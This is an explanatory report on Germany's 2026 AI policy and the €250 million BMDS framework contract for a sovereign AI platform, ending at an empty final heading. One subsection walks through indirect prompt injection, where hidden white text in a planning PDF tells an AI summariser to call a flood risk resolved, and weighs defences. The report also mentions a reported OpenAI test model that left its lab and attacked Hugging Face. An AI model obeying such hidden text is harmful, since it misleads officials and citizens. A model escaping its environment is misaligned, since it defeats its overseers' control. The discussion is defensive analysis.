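# The German government's €250 million for secure AI and its position on AI-generated code

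## What the German government said in October 2026

In October 2026 the German federal government answered two sets of questions from parliament, one about the security of advanced AI models and the other about AI-generated code. AI-generated code here means code that an AI model wrote wholly or partly, whether or not a person edited it afterwards. The news service of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, published a short notice about each answer on 27 October. According to *Bundesregierung will Standards für KI-Sicherheit stärken* (2026), the government sees a need for more research on the security of powerful AI, is expanding its own capacity to assess advanced models independently, and supports common security standards. The other notice, *Bundesregierung* (2026), has a headline that ends "Keine Offenlegungspflicht bei KI-Code", or "no disclosure duty for AI code". It opens with the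 government's favourable view of AI in software development, including for software that federal bodies buy.

Hesse (2026), in *Bundesregierung*, combined the two answers the same morning for the German technology site mobiFlip, under a headline about €250 million for secure AI and no labelling requirement. In the article, Hesse gives the sum as "up to" €250 million, for a framework contract on secure and sovereign AI platform services. A framework contract fixes terms and suppliers in advance, and authorities place individual orders later, so they may order at most €250 million and may well order less. The contract covers rented computing and tools on which federal offices can build and run AI applications, and is not a new fund for safety research. The money was probably not new in October either, since the figure closely matches a contract that the digital ministry had awarded in May.

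### The questions

Both answers were to questions from the AfD (Alternative für Deutschland), the far-right party that is the largest opposition group in the Bundestag. Its two papers have consecutive numbers, 21/8324 and 21/8325 (21 is the current electoral term), so the group probably filed them together, although the news service covered them eight days apart.

The Bundestag published the earlier notice, *AfD erkundigt sich nach Vibe Coding* (2026), on 12 October. "Vibe coding" is slang for describing a program in plain language and letting an AI model write it, often with little inspection of the result. In document 21/8324, the AfD asked about the security risks of using AI to program software for the federal administration and how the government assures the quality of such software.

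Paper 21/8325 starts with Mythos, a model from the American AI company Anthropic that can quickly find weaknesses in existing code. The Bundestag's news service covered the paper on 20 October in *AfD fragt nach Risiken und Grenzen großer KI-Sprachmodelle* (2026). As the headline indicates, the questions also cover the risks and limits of large language models in general.

The subjects make it fairly clear that the answer on code belongs to 21/8324 and the answer on security standards to 21/8325. Hesse's summary names Mythos.

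In a third paper from that time, 21/8351, the AfD group asked what specific tasks the German AI Safety and Security Institute would have, according to the Bundestag news service's *AfD will Details zum AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026). The institute is a new federal body that is to assess advanced AI models. The government had decided on it on 8 June, but in August Pralle, Frei and colleagues still described its scope as unsettled in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (2026).

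### What an answer to a minor interpellation is worth

All three papers are minor interpellations (Kleine Anfragen), sets of written questions from a group in the Bundestag that the federal government must answer in writing. The Bundestag does not vote on the answer and normally does not debate it. Opposition groups submit minor interpellations often because doing so takes little effort and puts the government on record.

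On 17 July 2026 the Bundestag printed *Nutzung von generativer Künstlicher Intelligenz durch die Bundesregierung*, a Left Party paper by Lemke, Vogtschmidt and colleagues (2026). The newspaper *Die Zeit* had reported that an AI model wrote at least one of the digital minister's speeches in full, and the members wanted to know how the government uses such tools. The federal government's reply (Bundesregierung, 2026) is dated 31 July, within the fourteen-day deadline that the Bundestag's rules of procedure have long set and that its president can extend.

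One ministry usually drafts the answer on behalf of the whole cabinet. Silke Launert of the research ministry, for example, sent the Bundesregierung's *Forschungssicherheit und wissenschaftliche Kooperationen mit China* (2026) to the Bundestag's president with a covering letter that used the standard formula "namens der Bundesregierung" (in the name of the federal government). An answer is therefore better evidence of government policy than an interview with a minister.

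The Federal Constitutional Court derives the government's duty to answer the Bundestag's questions from Germany's constitution, the Basic Law. In 2017 it found that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights by withholding information about the railway company Deutsche Bahn and about bank supervision. The government can still withhold some information for security reasons. In December 2026 it declined to reveal part of the spending and contracts under its IT security programme CyberGovSecure, arguing that details of individual measures and purchases could help outsiders work out how the administration protects itself (Bundestag news service, *Bundesregierung äußert sich zu Umsetzung von CyberGovSecure*, 2026). An answer about secure AI can omit details for the same reason.

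The government's answer to parliament does not create law. If the government misleads parliament, it breaches a duty and will probably suffer politically. But a supplier cannot sue on the basis of an answer, and the government can later change the policy without repealing anything. To spend money, it needs a budget passed by the Bundestag, and an authority has to sign a contract and place orders. To require suppliers to tell the buyer which code an AI model produced, it needs a statute or a contract clause.

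According to Hesse's summary of the government's answer, the standard purchasing terms "currently" (derzeit) contain no special duty to label AI-generated parts of the code. This describes the terms as they stood in October 2026. The government did not prohibit disclosure, and such a statement would not stop an authority from asking for it in a particular contract.

### The ministry, the two agencies and the contract terms

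Four German abbreviations recur in everything that follows.

The Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS), led by Karsten Wildberger, awarded the AI platform contract. In *Ein Jahr Bundesministerium für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026), the government answered questions from the Greens in May 2026 about the new ministry's first twelve months. The ministry's main source of power over other ministries is its right to approve federal IT spending, which is in effect a veto. It has made full use of this veto since work on the 2027 budget began, according to the Bundestag's *Arbeiten zur Gründung der IT-Einkauforganisationen laufen* (2026). A shared AI platform fits the government's aims for the veto, which are to stop ministries from developing the same thing twice and to enforce common IT standards, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung setzt auf zentrale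 IT-Steuerung* (2026).

The threat assessment in the October 2026 answer on AI security comes from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the national cybersecurity authority. BSI's best-known publication is its yearly report on the state of IT security in Germany. The interior minister and BSI's president presented the 2025 edition in November 2025, and follow-up questions from the AfD led to the Bundesregierung's *Lagebericht 2025 des Bundesamtes für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik* (2025).

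ITZBund, the federal administration's central IT service provider, was involved with AI before BMDS existed. A 2024 research ministry paper (BMBF 2024) describes a plan for the ministries to jointly order AI infrastructure and applications from ITZBund for use across the federal administration. According to Hesse, ITZBund has additional contract clauses for sensitive software development.

EVB-IT are the standard contract terms that German public bodies use to buy IT goods and services. Purchasing offices start from these templates and add terms as needed. A general duty to disclose AI-generated code would most naturally go in the templates, so the government pointed to them when asked about disclosure.

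### The measures and the headline

Hesse lists four things the government is doing about the risks of powerful AI:

- It is expanding the German AI Safety and Security Institute, for independent assessment of powerful AI.
- It is working on common security standards and reliable test procedures.
- It is providing up to €250 million for the framework contract on AI platform services.
- It runs security checks on IT systems and monitors them continuously.

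The Bundestag notice supports the claims about independent assessment and common standards. The €250 million figure, the monitoring of IT systems and the remaining details of both answers given here come only from Hesse's press summary.

BSI expects AI to increase the danger from cyberattacks, mainly because attackers could exploit flaws sooner after they become public, leaving operators less time to fix them. BSI also examined a July 2026 incident in which a test model from OpenAI reportedly left a laboratory environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested the model itself. The government plans no separate report on the overall risks of generative AI, and refers instead to its continuous monitoring and to existing European rules.

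Hesse reports that the government values AI coding assistants because they can speed up development and improve quality, and that federal employees are to receive the training the law requires before using the assistants.

Hesse says openly that the article draws on two government answers. The government gave the €250 million figure in reply to questions about Mythos and language models, and described the purchasing terms in reply to questions about programming. The "but" in the headline wrongly suggests a single decision to pay for security and then hold back on transparency. The article also mixes up its links. Its sentence about coding assistants leads to the notice on security standards, although the notice on code is the one that opens with that subject.

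The €250 million platform contract is unrelated to an item of the same size in Germany's draft federal budget for 2027. *Bund verschleiert KI-Ausgaben* (Menhard, 2026), an analysis of the draft for the news site netzpolitik.org, reports that funding for "digital infrastructure for distributed data processing and AI" rises from €10 million to €250 million. This item is in the special fund for infrastructure, which sits outside the core budget. The economy ministry manages it, not BMDS, and it largely pays for Germany's part in a joint European programme of industrial projects.

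Menhard's larger complaint is that nobody outside the government can tell how much it spends on AI. Only three of the more than 80 items in the digital ministry's section of the core budget have AI in their description. The ministry cites €80 million for AI applications in administration and business, but did not respond when Menhard asked for a breakdown of its AI spending. Stephanie Gast Zepeda of the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation tried to work out the whole government's total from the 2026 core budget. Items with a clear connection to AI came to more than €800 million. After she checked the explanatory notes within those items, just under €400 million remained, of which only about €125 million was unambiguously for AI.

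Comparing the €250 million with these numbers does not show that the government has doubled or tripled its effort. A budget item is the amount a ministry may spend in one year, while the ceiling value of a framework contract limits what authorities may order over the contract's whole life. Authorities pay for those orders out of their budgets, so adding the two together would count some of the money twice.

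### What "secure AI" can mean

The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, so *KI-Sicherheit* can refer to quite different problems. The October measures address at least three of them.

The platform contract is about the security of AI systems themselves. A federal office that puts citizens' files through a language model needs to know who can read them, where the computers are, and whether a foreign government or supplier could cut off the service or take control of it. "Sovereign" refers to that last concern. A model that gives bad advice could still meet all of these requirements.

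BSI's warning about shorter reaction times concerns security against attackers who use AI. The systems they threaten, such as an old tax database, may contain no AI. It is hard to say how much the federal administration already faces such attacks. In November the government said it had so far been unable to prove any direct use of generative AI in security incidents at federal bodies, but assumed that attackers already use it to support their work, according to the Bundestag news service's *KI-Einsatz bei Cyberangriffen nur eingeschränkt nachweisbar* (2026). The lack of proof is weak evidence that attackers aren't using AI, since people can seldom tell from a phishing email or a piece of malicious code whether AI helped write it.

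Another concern is the safety of model behaviour, meaning whether a model does what its developers and users intend, especially when it acts with little supervision. The AfD had raised this more than a year earlier, in questions that led to the Bundesregierung's *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (2025). AfD members argued there that fundamental risks from AI were no longer merely theoretical and were already appearing in experiments. Of the four October measures, the institute is the most relevant to this problem and secure hosting the least. The OpenAI incident involves both this problem and AI-aided attack, since by Hesse's account the model was the attacker.

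AI-generated code doesn't fit neatly into any of these meanings. Once a supplier has delivered a program, it is ordinary software that can run without an AI model, and the buyer's concern is whether it has flaws. Models like Mythos connect AI-generated code to the rest of the subject because they could let an attacker search existing code for weaknesses quickly and cheaply. That would make a flaw in government software more dangerous, whether a person or a model introduced it.

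## The €250 million contract, from tender to award

On 20 October 2025, BMDS (2025) invited companies to compete for a framework contract to provide platform as a service (PaaS) for AI applications on a "powerful, secure and sovereign" cloud. The invitation was published as notice 688455-2025 in TED (Tenders Electronic Daily), the online journal where public bodies in the EU must advertise their larger purchases. Seven months later the ministry signed with two suppliers: T-Systems, the IT services arm of Deutsche Telekom, and SVA, a German IT company.

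### The tender

BMDS used a negotiated procedure with a prior call for competition. Companies first apply to take part, and the buyer checks which of them could do the work and invites a shortlist to bid. The buyer may then discuss the bids with the bidders and ask for better ones, which it may not do in an ordinary open tender. BMDS kept the option of skipping the talks and choosing from the first bids.

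Companies had until 18 November 2025 to apply. *BMDS AI Platform* (Publications Office of the EU, 2025), an official summary of the tender, gives the same deadline and the same plan for two suppliers. It lists the contract's value as not available, but the full notice includes it.

The entry requirements favoured companies that already ran large clouds. An applicant needed average turnover of at least €10 million a year from cloud platform services over the previous three years, and three reference projects since 2022, each with more than 2,000 simultaneous users. References could earn up to 39 points in the selection, compared with 10 for quality assurance and 7 for technical equipment. BMDS nevertheless marked the tender as especially suitable for start-ups. A company too young to meet the turnover requirement could rely on another company's figures, so start-ups had a realistic chance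 mainly as partners of bigger firms.

Price counted for 30% of each bid's score. Performance, security and sovereignty counted for 20% each, and the quality of the technical plan for 10%. A cheap bid that scored poorly on security and sovereignty could easily lose to a more expensive one.

The ministry could exclude companies from countries without a procurement agreement with the EU, deciding case by case. This clause probably did not apply to Google, because the United States has joined the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement and BMDS stated that the agreement covered this tender.

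### The bids, the complaint and the signature

The result is in a second TED notice, number 419924-2026. *KI-Cloud und GovTech* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on the German AI site KIberblick, cites EU procurement data showing 11 requests to participate and six bids. BMDS had planned to invite four to seven applicants to bid, so if it kept to that limit, at least four of the 11 could not bid. The contract is dated 19 May 2026.

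A rival group challenged the decision before the ministry could sign. osna.fm's *Google Consortium Challenges German Government's Quest for Sovereign Cloud Deal*, online by 27 April, relays a report by the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* that a consortium around Google had complained at the last minute about the plan to choose SAP, Germany's largest software company, and Deutsche Telekom. Google's partner was adesso, a German IT services company.

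Chizhik (2026) writes in *Germany Stack*, an article for the trade magazine cloudmagazin, that the consortium filed the complaint with the public procurement tribunal in May. Both dates could be right, because a challenge under German law has two steps. A bidder first objects to the buyer. If the buyer refuses to change its decision, the bidder has 15 days to apply to the tribunal, which for federal contracts sits in Bonn. Once the tribunal tells the buyer about the application, the buyer may not award the contract until the case is over. Even an unsuccessful complaint can therefore delay a large contract for weeks.

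Google and adesso then withdrew their complaint. Deutsche Telekom announced in *Telekom to build sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* that this had cleared the way for the platform. Neither Deutsche Telekom nor Chizhik explains what the complaint was about or why the two companies dropped it. Because the complaint was withdrawn, the tribunal did not decide whether the ministry had judged the bids correctly.

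The best date for the contract award is 19 May, which comes from the official award notice. Chizhik gives 21 May, and T-Systems' *Sovereign AI platform for the German federal government* (2026) appeared on 22 May. These later dates are probably those of the public announcements.

There is also some confusion about who won. The award notice names only T-Systems and SVA, and Cornelißen reports that it lists their subcontractors as not yet known. The other names come from statements by the companies and the press. SAP is T-Systems' technology partner, and T-Systems describes their joint offer as the top-ranked bid. SVA is working with Codesphere, a software company from Karlsruhe, and with Schwarz Digits, the IT division of the retail group that owns Lidl. Schwarz Digits provides the underlying cloud, STACKIT.

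Chizhik reports that the T-Systems group gets roughly 70% of the contract and the SVA group 30%. osna.fm also reports 30% for SVA and Schwarz Digits, and says two winners were chosen to avoid dependence on one supplier. Both reports may draw on the same newspaper story, so they may not be independent confirmation of the split. The tender notice provides for two suppliers but does not divide the orders between them. If the split is right and applies to the full ceiling value, the T-Systems group would get about €174.7 million and the SVA group €74.9 million. Those would be upper limits, since the contract guarantees neither group any income.

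### How the framework contract works

Two bodies can place individual orders under the framework contract. BMDS can order for itself and for any part of the federal administration, including ITZBund. Govdigital, a cooperative of public IT service providers, can order for itself and its members.

Calling the whole €250 million federal money is a little misleading. T-Systems presents the platform as shared infrastructure for the federal government, the states and the municipalities, and under the tender notice, bodies outside the federal administration get access through govdigital. Each body is bound only by the order placed for it. An order for a city's IT provider would use up part of the same ceiling, but the federal government would not normally pay for it.

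BMDS ruled out a second round of competition for individual orders. Under some framework contracts, suppliers compete again for each order, which can push prices down. Here T-Systems and SVA work on the terms they agreed in May. EU law allows this if the contract fixes all the terms and the tender documents explain how the buyer chooses between the suppliers, for example by a 70/30 split.

The suppliers have no right to a minimum volume of orders, and BMDS asked bidders in the notice to take this into account in their prices. That puts much of the risk on the suppliers, who may have to prepare expensive computing capacity before they know how much the administration will use. They have probably raised their prices to cover this risk.

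The basic term is one year. BMDS can extend it by a year up to three times, for a maximum of four years, and it alone decides whether to do so. If the ministry is disappointed with the platform, it can let the contract expire after the first year, even if it has ordered far less than the ceiling.

There are two values in the tender notice:

- The estimated value is €208 million net over four years, or an average of €52 million a year.
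- The ceiling value is €249.6 million net over four years, or an average of €62.4 million a year.

The averages are not annual limits, so the ministry could order little in the first year, while the platform is being set up, and much more in the third.

"Net" means before value-added tax. German authorities mostly cannot reclaim this tax, so at the standard rate of 19%, spending the full ceiling would cost them about €297 million. The estimate with tax added is €247.5 million, which also rounds to €250 million. The government said "up to" €250 million, which suggests that it meant the ceiling.

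The ceiling is exactly 20% higher than the estimate. BMDS does not explain the margin, but a likely reason is the EU Court of Justice's 2021 ruling in *Simonsen & Weel* (C-23/20). The court held that a buyer must state the maximum quantity or value of a framework contract in advance, and that the contract has no further effect once orders reach that maximum. A buyer that sets the ceiling at its best estimate would therefore have to tender again early if demand exceeded it.

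Reaching the ceiling would stop authorities from placing new orders, but orders already placed would remain valid. EU law allows some changes to a running contract. For example, a buyer may make a change that is not substantial, or add services that have become necessary if using a new supplier for them would cause serious technical or economic problems. These exceptions have their own conditions and limits, and a buyer cannot use them simply to continue ordering as before.

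### Whether the October answer refers to this contract

The BMDS contract fits every part of the October answer as Hesse summarised it. Its ceiling rounds to €250 million, and it covers platform services for AI on a cloud that the ministry wanted to be "secure and sovereign", the same adjectives Hesse uses. The ministry signed it five months before the answer, early enough for the government to list it as a measure already under way.

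Still, the identification is an inference. Hesse names no buyer, supplier or tender number. A match in the sum alone would prove little, because another public cloud contract from the same spring has almost the same ceiling. Its buyer is GovTech Platforms GmbH, a subsidiary of GovTech Deutschland, an association that promotes digital technology in public administration. The data that Cornelißen collected show how the two contracts differ:

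| | Federal AI platform | GovTech cloud contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer | BMDS, for the federal government | GovTech Platforms GmbH |
| Purpose | Platform services for AI applications | Portal for ordering and paying for cloud resources |
| Ceiling value | €249.6 million net | €250 million |
| Term | One year plus three optional years | Two years plus two optional years |
| Bids | 6 | 3 |
| Supplier | T-Systems and SVA | Bechtle |
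| Date of contract | 19 May 2026 | 29 April 2026 |

Bechtle, a large German IT company, acts as a broker. Through its portal, GovTech projects such as the health platform MEDI:CUS can obtain computing and storage from several cloud companies. Schwarz Digits' *STACKIT included in the cloud portfolio of GovTech Deutschland’s €250 million framework* (2026) advertises this framework, too, as sovereign access to infrastructure and AI services for government agencies. The two contracts could easily be confused because both involve €250 million and are described as sovereign.

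The government's €250 million probably refers to the BMDS contract. Bechtle's portal is for buying cloud resources in general, and AI services are only part of what it offers. Its providers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as European ones such as STACKIT, so it would be odd for the government to cite it as its example of sovereign AI. The government also listed the €250 million among its own measures, whereas the buyer in the Bechtle contract is an association's subsidiary.

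BMDS has ties to the association, which complicates that last point. According to Cornelißen, the ministry has been a full member of GovTech Deutschland since January 2026. One of its state secretaries, Markus Richter, chairs the association's presidium, and another ministry official sits on the board. The government says that GovTech Platforms' management decides on contracts and that federal employees take no part in those decisions.

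Deutsche Telekom and STACKIT offer their clouds through Bechtle's portal and also have a part in the federal platform. Codesphere, SVA's partner, won a separate GovTech contract for software that runs applications across several clouds. That contract's ceiling rose from €25 million to €30.78 million between two notices, and Cornelißen could not find the reason in the TED data. Cornelißen does not treat the overlap between suppliers as evidence that the awards were connected. Few companies can supply this kind of infrastructure in Germany, so some overlap is to be expected.

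The distinction between the contracts matters because GovTech Deutschland is involved in a separate dispute. Municipal IT providers and a working group of the Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's computer science society, accuse the association of building a separate set of platforms alongside the official bodies. The Bechtle contract is central to the working group's paper. Critics also object that ministries might hire the association or its subsidiary without a tender. That objection does not apply to either €250 million contract, since several companies competed for each.

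In November, in document 21/9030, the government answered questions from the Greens about GovTech. Cornelißen notes that the answer mentioned neither of the two contracts, so it does not show which one the government meant in October.

### Authorised, committed or spent

The €250 million is a ceiling value. The Bundestag still has to authorise the money, and an authority has to place orders and pay for them. Calling the sum a pledge wrongly suggests that the government has set the money aside. Chizhik went further in May, writing that around €250 million was "flowing into" the AI cloud.

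The tender notice indicates how much money the ministry could count on in October 2025. BMDS described €200 million as secured, but added that it had only a "reasoned expectation" of securing €195 million of this. Funding for a further €49.5 million was still uncertain. On a strict reading, only €5 million, or 2% of the ceiling, was secured without reservation. The ministry published these figures before the Bundestag passed the 2026 budget, and more money has probably become available since.

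A four-year contract can hardly have all its funding in place at the start, because the Bundestag passes the federal budget year by year. It can also authorise a ministry to make commitments for later years, but this only allows the ministry to sign and doesn't require it to spend. At the maximum average rate, orders would come to about €74 million a year with tax, nearly all of the €80 million that BMDS cites for AI applications in administration and business. Authorities could come close to the contract's ceiling only if other budgets paid for a good part of the orders, or if the ministry's own AI budget grew.

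The ministry committed to terms and prices when it signed in May, but it commits money only when BMDS or govdigital places an order. Cornelißen's comparison, published six months after the signing, includes no orders. This is weak evidence that there were none, because EU law does not require buyers to publish a notice for each order under a framework contract. Some orders are likely, since the tender named two applications that were to run on the platform first, and Chizhik expected the suppliers to start building the platform in 2026. The amount spent by the time of the October answer may still have been quite small, because invoices normally follow the work.

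The ministry's first decision on whether to extend the contract should come by about May 2027, if the one-year term began with the signature.

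## What the federal AI platform provides and how it is secured

The federal AI platform lets government offices run AI software, for example to summarise case files or translate letters, without buying their own servers. Deutsche Telekom calls the platform a key building block of the Germany Stack (Deutschland-Stack), a planned set of common technical standards and services for the federal government, the states and the municipalities.

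### From the data centre to the application

The lowest layer consists of data centres with graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Large language models run too slowly on ordinary processors to serve thousands of officials at once. In its tender notice, BMDS asked for GPU capacity but did not specify a manufacturer or number of chips.

A cloud layer on top of the hardware divides the computing power among users. Developers pack each application into a container, a bundle of the program and everything it needs to run, so it behaves the same on different machines. BMDS wants the platform to be "cloud-agnostic", which means applications should not depend on one provider's cloud. The platform also has to connect to systems in the authorities' own data centres, so a city could keep its building register on its own server and send only individual documents to the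 platform.

The next layer is a set of tools for managing models, usually called MLOps (machine learning operations). To replace a translation model, for example, ITZBund staff would load the new version, test it on documents, release it to a few offices and watch the error rate and response times. If the translations got worse, they would go back to the old version. BMDS also wants "reproducible" operation, which should let staff restore the version that produced a particular result.

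BMDS does not name any models in its description of the service. In late 2025 the federal administration mainly used foreign models, according to an analysis by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, summarised in *Invisible Revolution* on the technology news site heise online. Major foreign models include Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Anyone can download these models and run them on their own computers, so officials can use them without sending their questions to the United States or China.

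The two supplier groups each cover the technical layers below the applications:

| | T-Systems group | SVA group |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with BMDS | T-Systems | SVA, also responsible for architecture and integration |
| Platform software | SAP | Codesphere |
| Cloud and data centres | Deutsche Telekom | STACKIT |

SAP will provide services from its Business Technology Platform, which will run on Deutsche Telekom's cloud in German data centres, according to Converge Digest's *Deutsche Telekom and SAP to Build Sovereign AI for Germany*. STACKIT's *A milestone for digital sovereignty* (2026) describes the division of work in the SVA group. Massow's cloudmagazin article *Germany’s Stack Goes Live* (2026) describes all the companies as one chain in which SVA integrates what T-Systems and SAP deliver. That is probably a misreading, since STACKIT describes SVA's role as part of its own consortium.

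### KIPITZ and the first applications

BMDS chose two applications to run on the platform first: KIPITZ and an AI application for speeding up planning and approval procedures.

KIPITZ is ITZBund's AI assistant platform for the federal administration. Officials can use it to process and summarise documents, manage their office's knowledge and translate texts. ITZBund developed the software in-house and its source code is closed, but the models it uses are open. According to heise online, the government planned €1.7 million for KIPITZ in the 2026 budget and estimated the hardware costs at €40 million. Renting GPUs through the framework contract could reduce the amount of hardware ITZBund has to buy.

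Renting also changes who controls the machines. Fraunhofer described the administration's open models as running on internal infrastructure. If KIPITZ moves to the platform, private companies will operate the computers that process officials' documents. Because these companies are German, this is very different from sending the files to an American chatbot, but the state could still have less direct control over KIPITZ on the "sovereign" platform than it had before.

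Each supplier group advertises KIPITZ as a use of its own cloud. Both claims could be true, because the platform is supposed to support applications across several clouds.

A separate register, the Marketplace of AI Possibilities (MaKI), lets authorities look up what others have developed. States and municipalities have had access since November 2024. An office could find an application in MaKI and then run it on the platform.

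There is less public information about the AI application for planning approvals. The papers for a railway line or a wind farm can run to thousands of pages, and a model could check them for missing documents, summarise expert reports or sort residents' objections. BMDS lists this application separately from KIPITZ, but Deutsche Telekom includes faster planning approvals among KIPITZ's functions.

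It is far from certain that such software will save much time. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger is convinced that Spark Workflow, his ministry's own AI software, will speed up administrative procedures considerably. But the digital expert Stefan Kaufmann, interviewed in *„Das sind Annahmen, die sich schwer belegen lassen“* (Menhard, 2026), said that many questions remained open and that the minister had not answered them.

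An earlier article, *Digitalministerium will KI-Agenten für die Verwaltung* (Menhard, 2026), attributes part of the slow progress to offices storing information in documents instead of as machine-readable data. Menhard objects that the ministry is promoting AI agents, which carry out several steps on their own, instead of fixing this. Menhard also objects that agents are opaque and make too many mistakes. If an applicant's details were in a database, an office could look them up with an ordinary query instead of using a model to find them in a PDF. A shared platform makes badly organised files easier to tolerate, so it could delay the move to structured data.

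### The security requirements and the threats behind them

BMDS left much of the detail to the service specification and the draft contract. In the notice, it asks for common mechanisms for identities and roles, encryption, logging, auditing, changes to the system and leaving the platform. Massow presents zero-trust access, customer-controlled keys and open-source components as mandatory. The notice only partly supports this. It mentions customer-controlled keys as an example of encryption, and its description of the service includes neither zero trust nor IT-Grundschutz. The contract may well be stricter. Security and sovereignty counted towards a bid's score, so bidders had good reason to offer more than the minimum.

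C5 (Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue) is BSI's list of security criteria for cloud providers. An independent auditor examines how a provider handles administrator accounts, software updates, backups and security incidents, and reports the results to the provider's customers. The simpler report covers how these measures were designed on a given date, while the more demanding one covers whether they worked over several months. The criteria are meant to protect against careless operation, such as leaving a former employee's account active.

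BMDS gave applicants up to 3 of the 13 points available for each reference project if the cloud service had a C5 report. This rewarded earlier work and did not by itself require a C5 report for the new platform. Massow nevertheless describes C5 and the international security standard ISO 27001 as the baseline, and C3A, a separate catalogue of sovereignty criteria, as the next hurdle.

IT-Grundschutz, also from BSI, is a method for securing a whole organisation, including its buildings, networks, servers, applications and staff. It addresses everyday weaknesses that a purely technical check can miss, such as an unlocked server room or the lack of a plan for power failures. BSI can certify the result, but the certificate applies to a defined set of systems, so a data centre's certificate would not automatically cover KIPITZ running inside it. STACKIT calls itself "BSI-certified" without naming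 the certificate. A C5 report alone would not justify that phrase, because C5 reports are issued by auditors rather than BSI.

By controlling the encryption keys, the office can defend its data against the provider or a foreign authority that pressures the provider. With "bring your own key" (BYOK), the office creates the key and hands it to the provider's key management system. With "hold your own key" (HYOK), the key stays in a system that the office controls. In both cases, the office can make the stored data unreadable by withdrawing the key.

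Massow's conclusion that the operator then has no access to readable data is too strong for an AI platform. A language model cannot normally summarise an encrypted file, so the platform has to decrypt the text first and hold it temporarily in the memory of the provider's machines. Specialised processors can shield this memory even from the operator, but neither BYOK nor HYOK includes that protection.

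Zero trust means the system checks every request, including those from inside its own network. It is meant to stop an intruder who has taken over one account from moving on to other systems. STACKIT combines it with "default deny", which blocks any access not expressly allowed. The company says this consistently prevents access by actors from other countries. An attacker could still use a stolen account with the right permissions or exploit a flaw in the checking software.

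Open standards and open-source components reduce dependence on one supplier. If T-Systems raised its prices or stopped the service, an office could more easily move its applications to a cloud with the same interfaces. Massow calls open source a contractual obligation, but BMDS asked for the "appropriate" use of open standards, open interfaces *or* open-source components. A supplier could apparently meet this wording with closed software that has open interfaces. However, BMDS did require experience with open-source technologies, which every reference project had to have used.

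Massow sensibly recommends that operators test a move to another provider in advance, because an exit clause is of little use in an emergency if exporting the data takes weeks of manual work.

### A planning application with hidden text

Suppose a company applies for permission to build a warehouse near a river. One of its PDFs contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to describe the flood risk as resolved. An official uploads the file and asks for a summary.

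The software extracts the text from the PDF, often including the white letters. It then combines this text with the official's request into a single input for the model. Developers train models to give priority to the user's request, but a model has no fully reliable way to tell that a sentence in the document is only material to summarise. The model may follow the hidden sentence and leave out the flood risk. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. The attacker needs no access to the system and only has to submit a document.

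Most of the requirements don't prevent this, because nobody has broken in. The data centre is in Germany, and the official is entitled to open the file. Encryption doesn't help, since the platform decrypts the hidden sentence with the rest of the PDF. Even an excellent C5 report would cover how the provider runs the cloud but provide little information about the summaries that a customer's application produces.

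IT-Grundschutz could help somewhat if ITZBund applied it to the application as well as the servers. A risk analysis might identify manipulated documents as a threat, although someone would still have to find a countermeasure.

Zero trust and narrowly defined roles limit the damage a hidden instruction can do. If the summarising software can read only the current file and cannot send emails, an instruction to forward a competitor's application will fail. A hidden instruction could still make the software write a false summary, because that needs no extra permissions. The protection is also weaker for the AI agents that the ministry wants, because they need wider permissions to be useful.

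If the logs include the extracted text, the model version and the summary, an investigator could later find the white sentence and search other applications for it. But the official first has to notice that something is wrong. Routine monitoring would probably miss one doctored file, because the response time and overall error rate would look normal.

Because the models are open, ITZBund can test several on manipulated documents and switch to the one that resists the manipulation best, but the applicant can also download the same models and try different wordings at home until one works.

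The better defences are checks by the application and by officials. The software can flag differences between the extracted text and what is visible on the page, and link each statement in the summary to a page so that it is quicker to check. Officials can also read the flood report themselves, and German administrative law makes the authority responsible for establishing the facts in any case. None of these measures is complete. For example, comparing the extracted and visible text would not catch an instruction printed in normal type on page 900 of an appendix.

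The government knows that manipulated data can distort an AI system's results. In an answer to the Left Party, printed as the Bundestag's *Einsatz Künstlicher Intelligenz im Geschäftsbereich der Bundesregierung* (2025), it refused to reveal which data the intelligence services use for AI, arguing that someone could falsify commercially available data before the services bought it. A planning office can't protect itself through secrecy, because it has to accept documents from the people who would benefit from misleading it.

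### The argument over European operators

Wildberger's case for the platform is mainly about control. According to Deutsche Telekom's announcement, the minister wants public administration to run on "infrastructure that we control ourselves". A German operator reduces two risks of relying on American providers. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities can demand data from companies under US jurisdiction, even when the data is stored in Europe. The US government could also impose sanctions that force an American provider to cut off a customer.

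It does not remove them entirely. Deutsche Telekom is the majority owner of T-Mobile US, and SAP does much of its business in the United States, so American authorities have some leverage over both. Customer-controlled keys help because a provider cannot hand over readable copies of stored files that it cannot decrypt.

Another argument for the contract is that public orders can help European providers grow and compete better with Amazon or Google. Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, whose company is the seller, says that Europe has a lot of catching up to do and presents the contract as a step towards that.

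The usual objection to a European platform is cost, because large American providers can spread the price of data centres and software development over many more customers. Without a public comparison of the bids, it is hard to say how much extra the administration pays, if anything, but the scoring shows that BMDS was prepared to pay more for sovereignty and security. Massow points out that the economics of such a platform depend on how heavily customers use it. GPUs cost nearly as much when they are idle, so someone has to bear the cost of unused capacity if demand is low.

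Another objection is that European operation does not end the dependence on foreign chips. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for AI processors, and their production depends heavily on Taiwan. If relations with Washington deteriorated, processors already in German data centres would keep working, but the operators would have trouble expanding or replacing their equipment, and export controls could make that impossible.

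Dependence on foreign models is less severe, at least in the short term. Meta cannot switch off a copy of Llama that ITZBund has already downloaded. Fraunhofer's researchers also note that the administration can switch models because it hosts them itself. They still see a strategic gap and consider developing openly available European language models a possible response. If foreign developers stopped releasing new models, the administration's models would fall further behind each month. Hosting a model in Germany also does not reveal what its developers trained into it.

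### Mistral, SAP and the one-euro stake in Cohere

In July 2026 the government hoped that European models would establish themselves in the long run and reduce dependence on the United States and China, according to *Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle* (2026). Two decisions that autumn are relevant to how it might achieve this.

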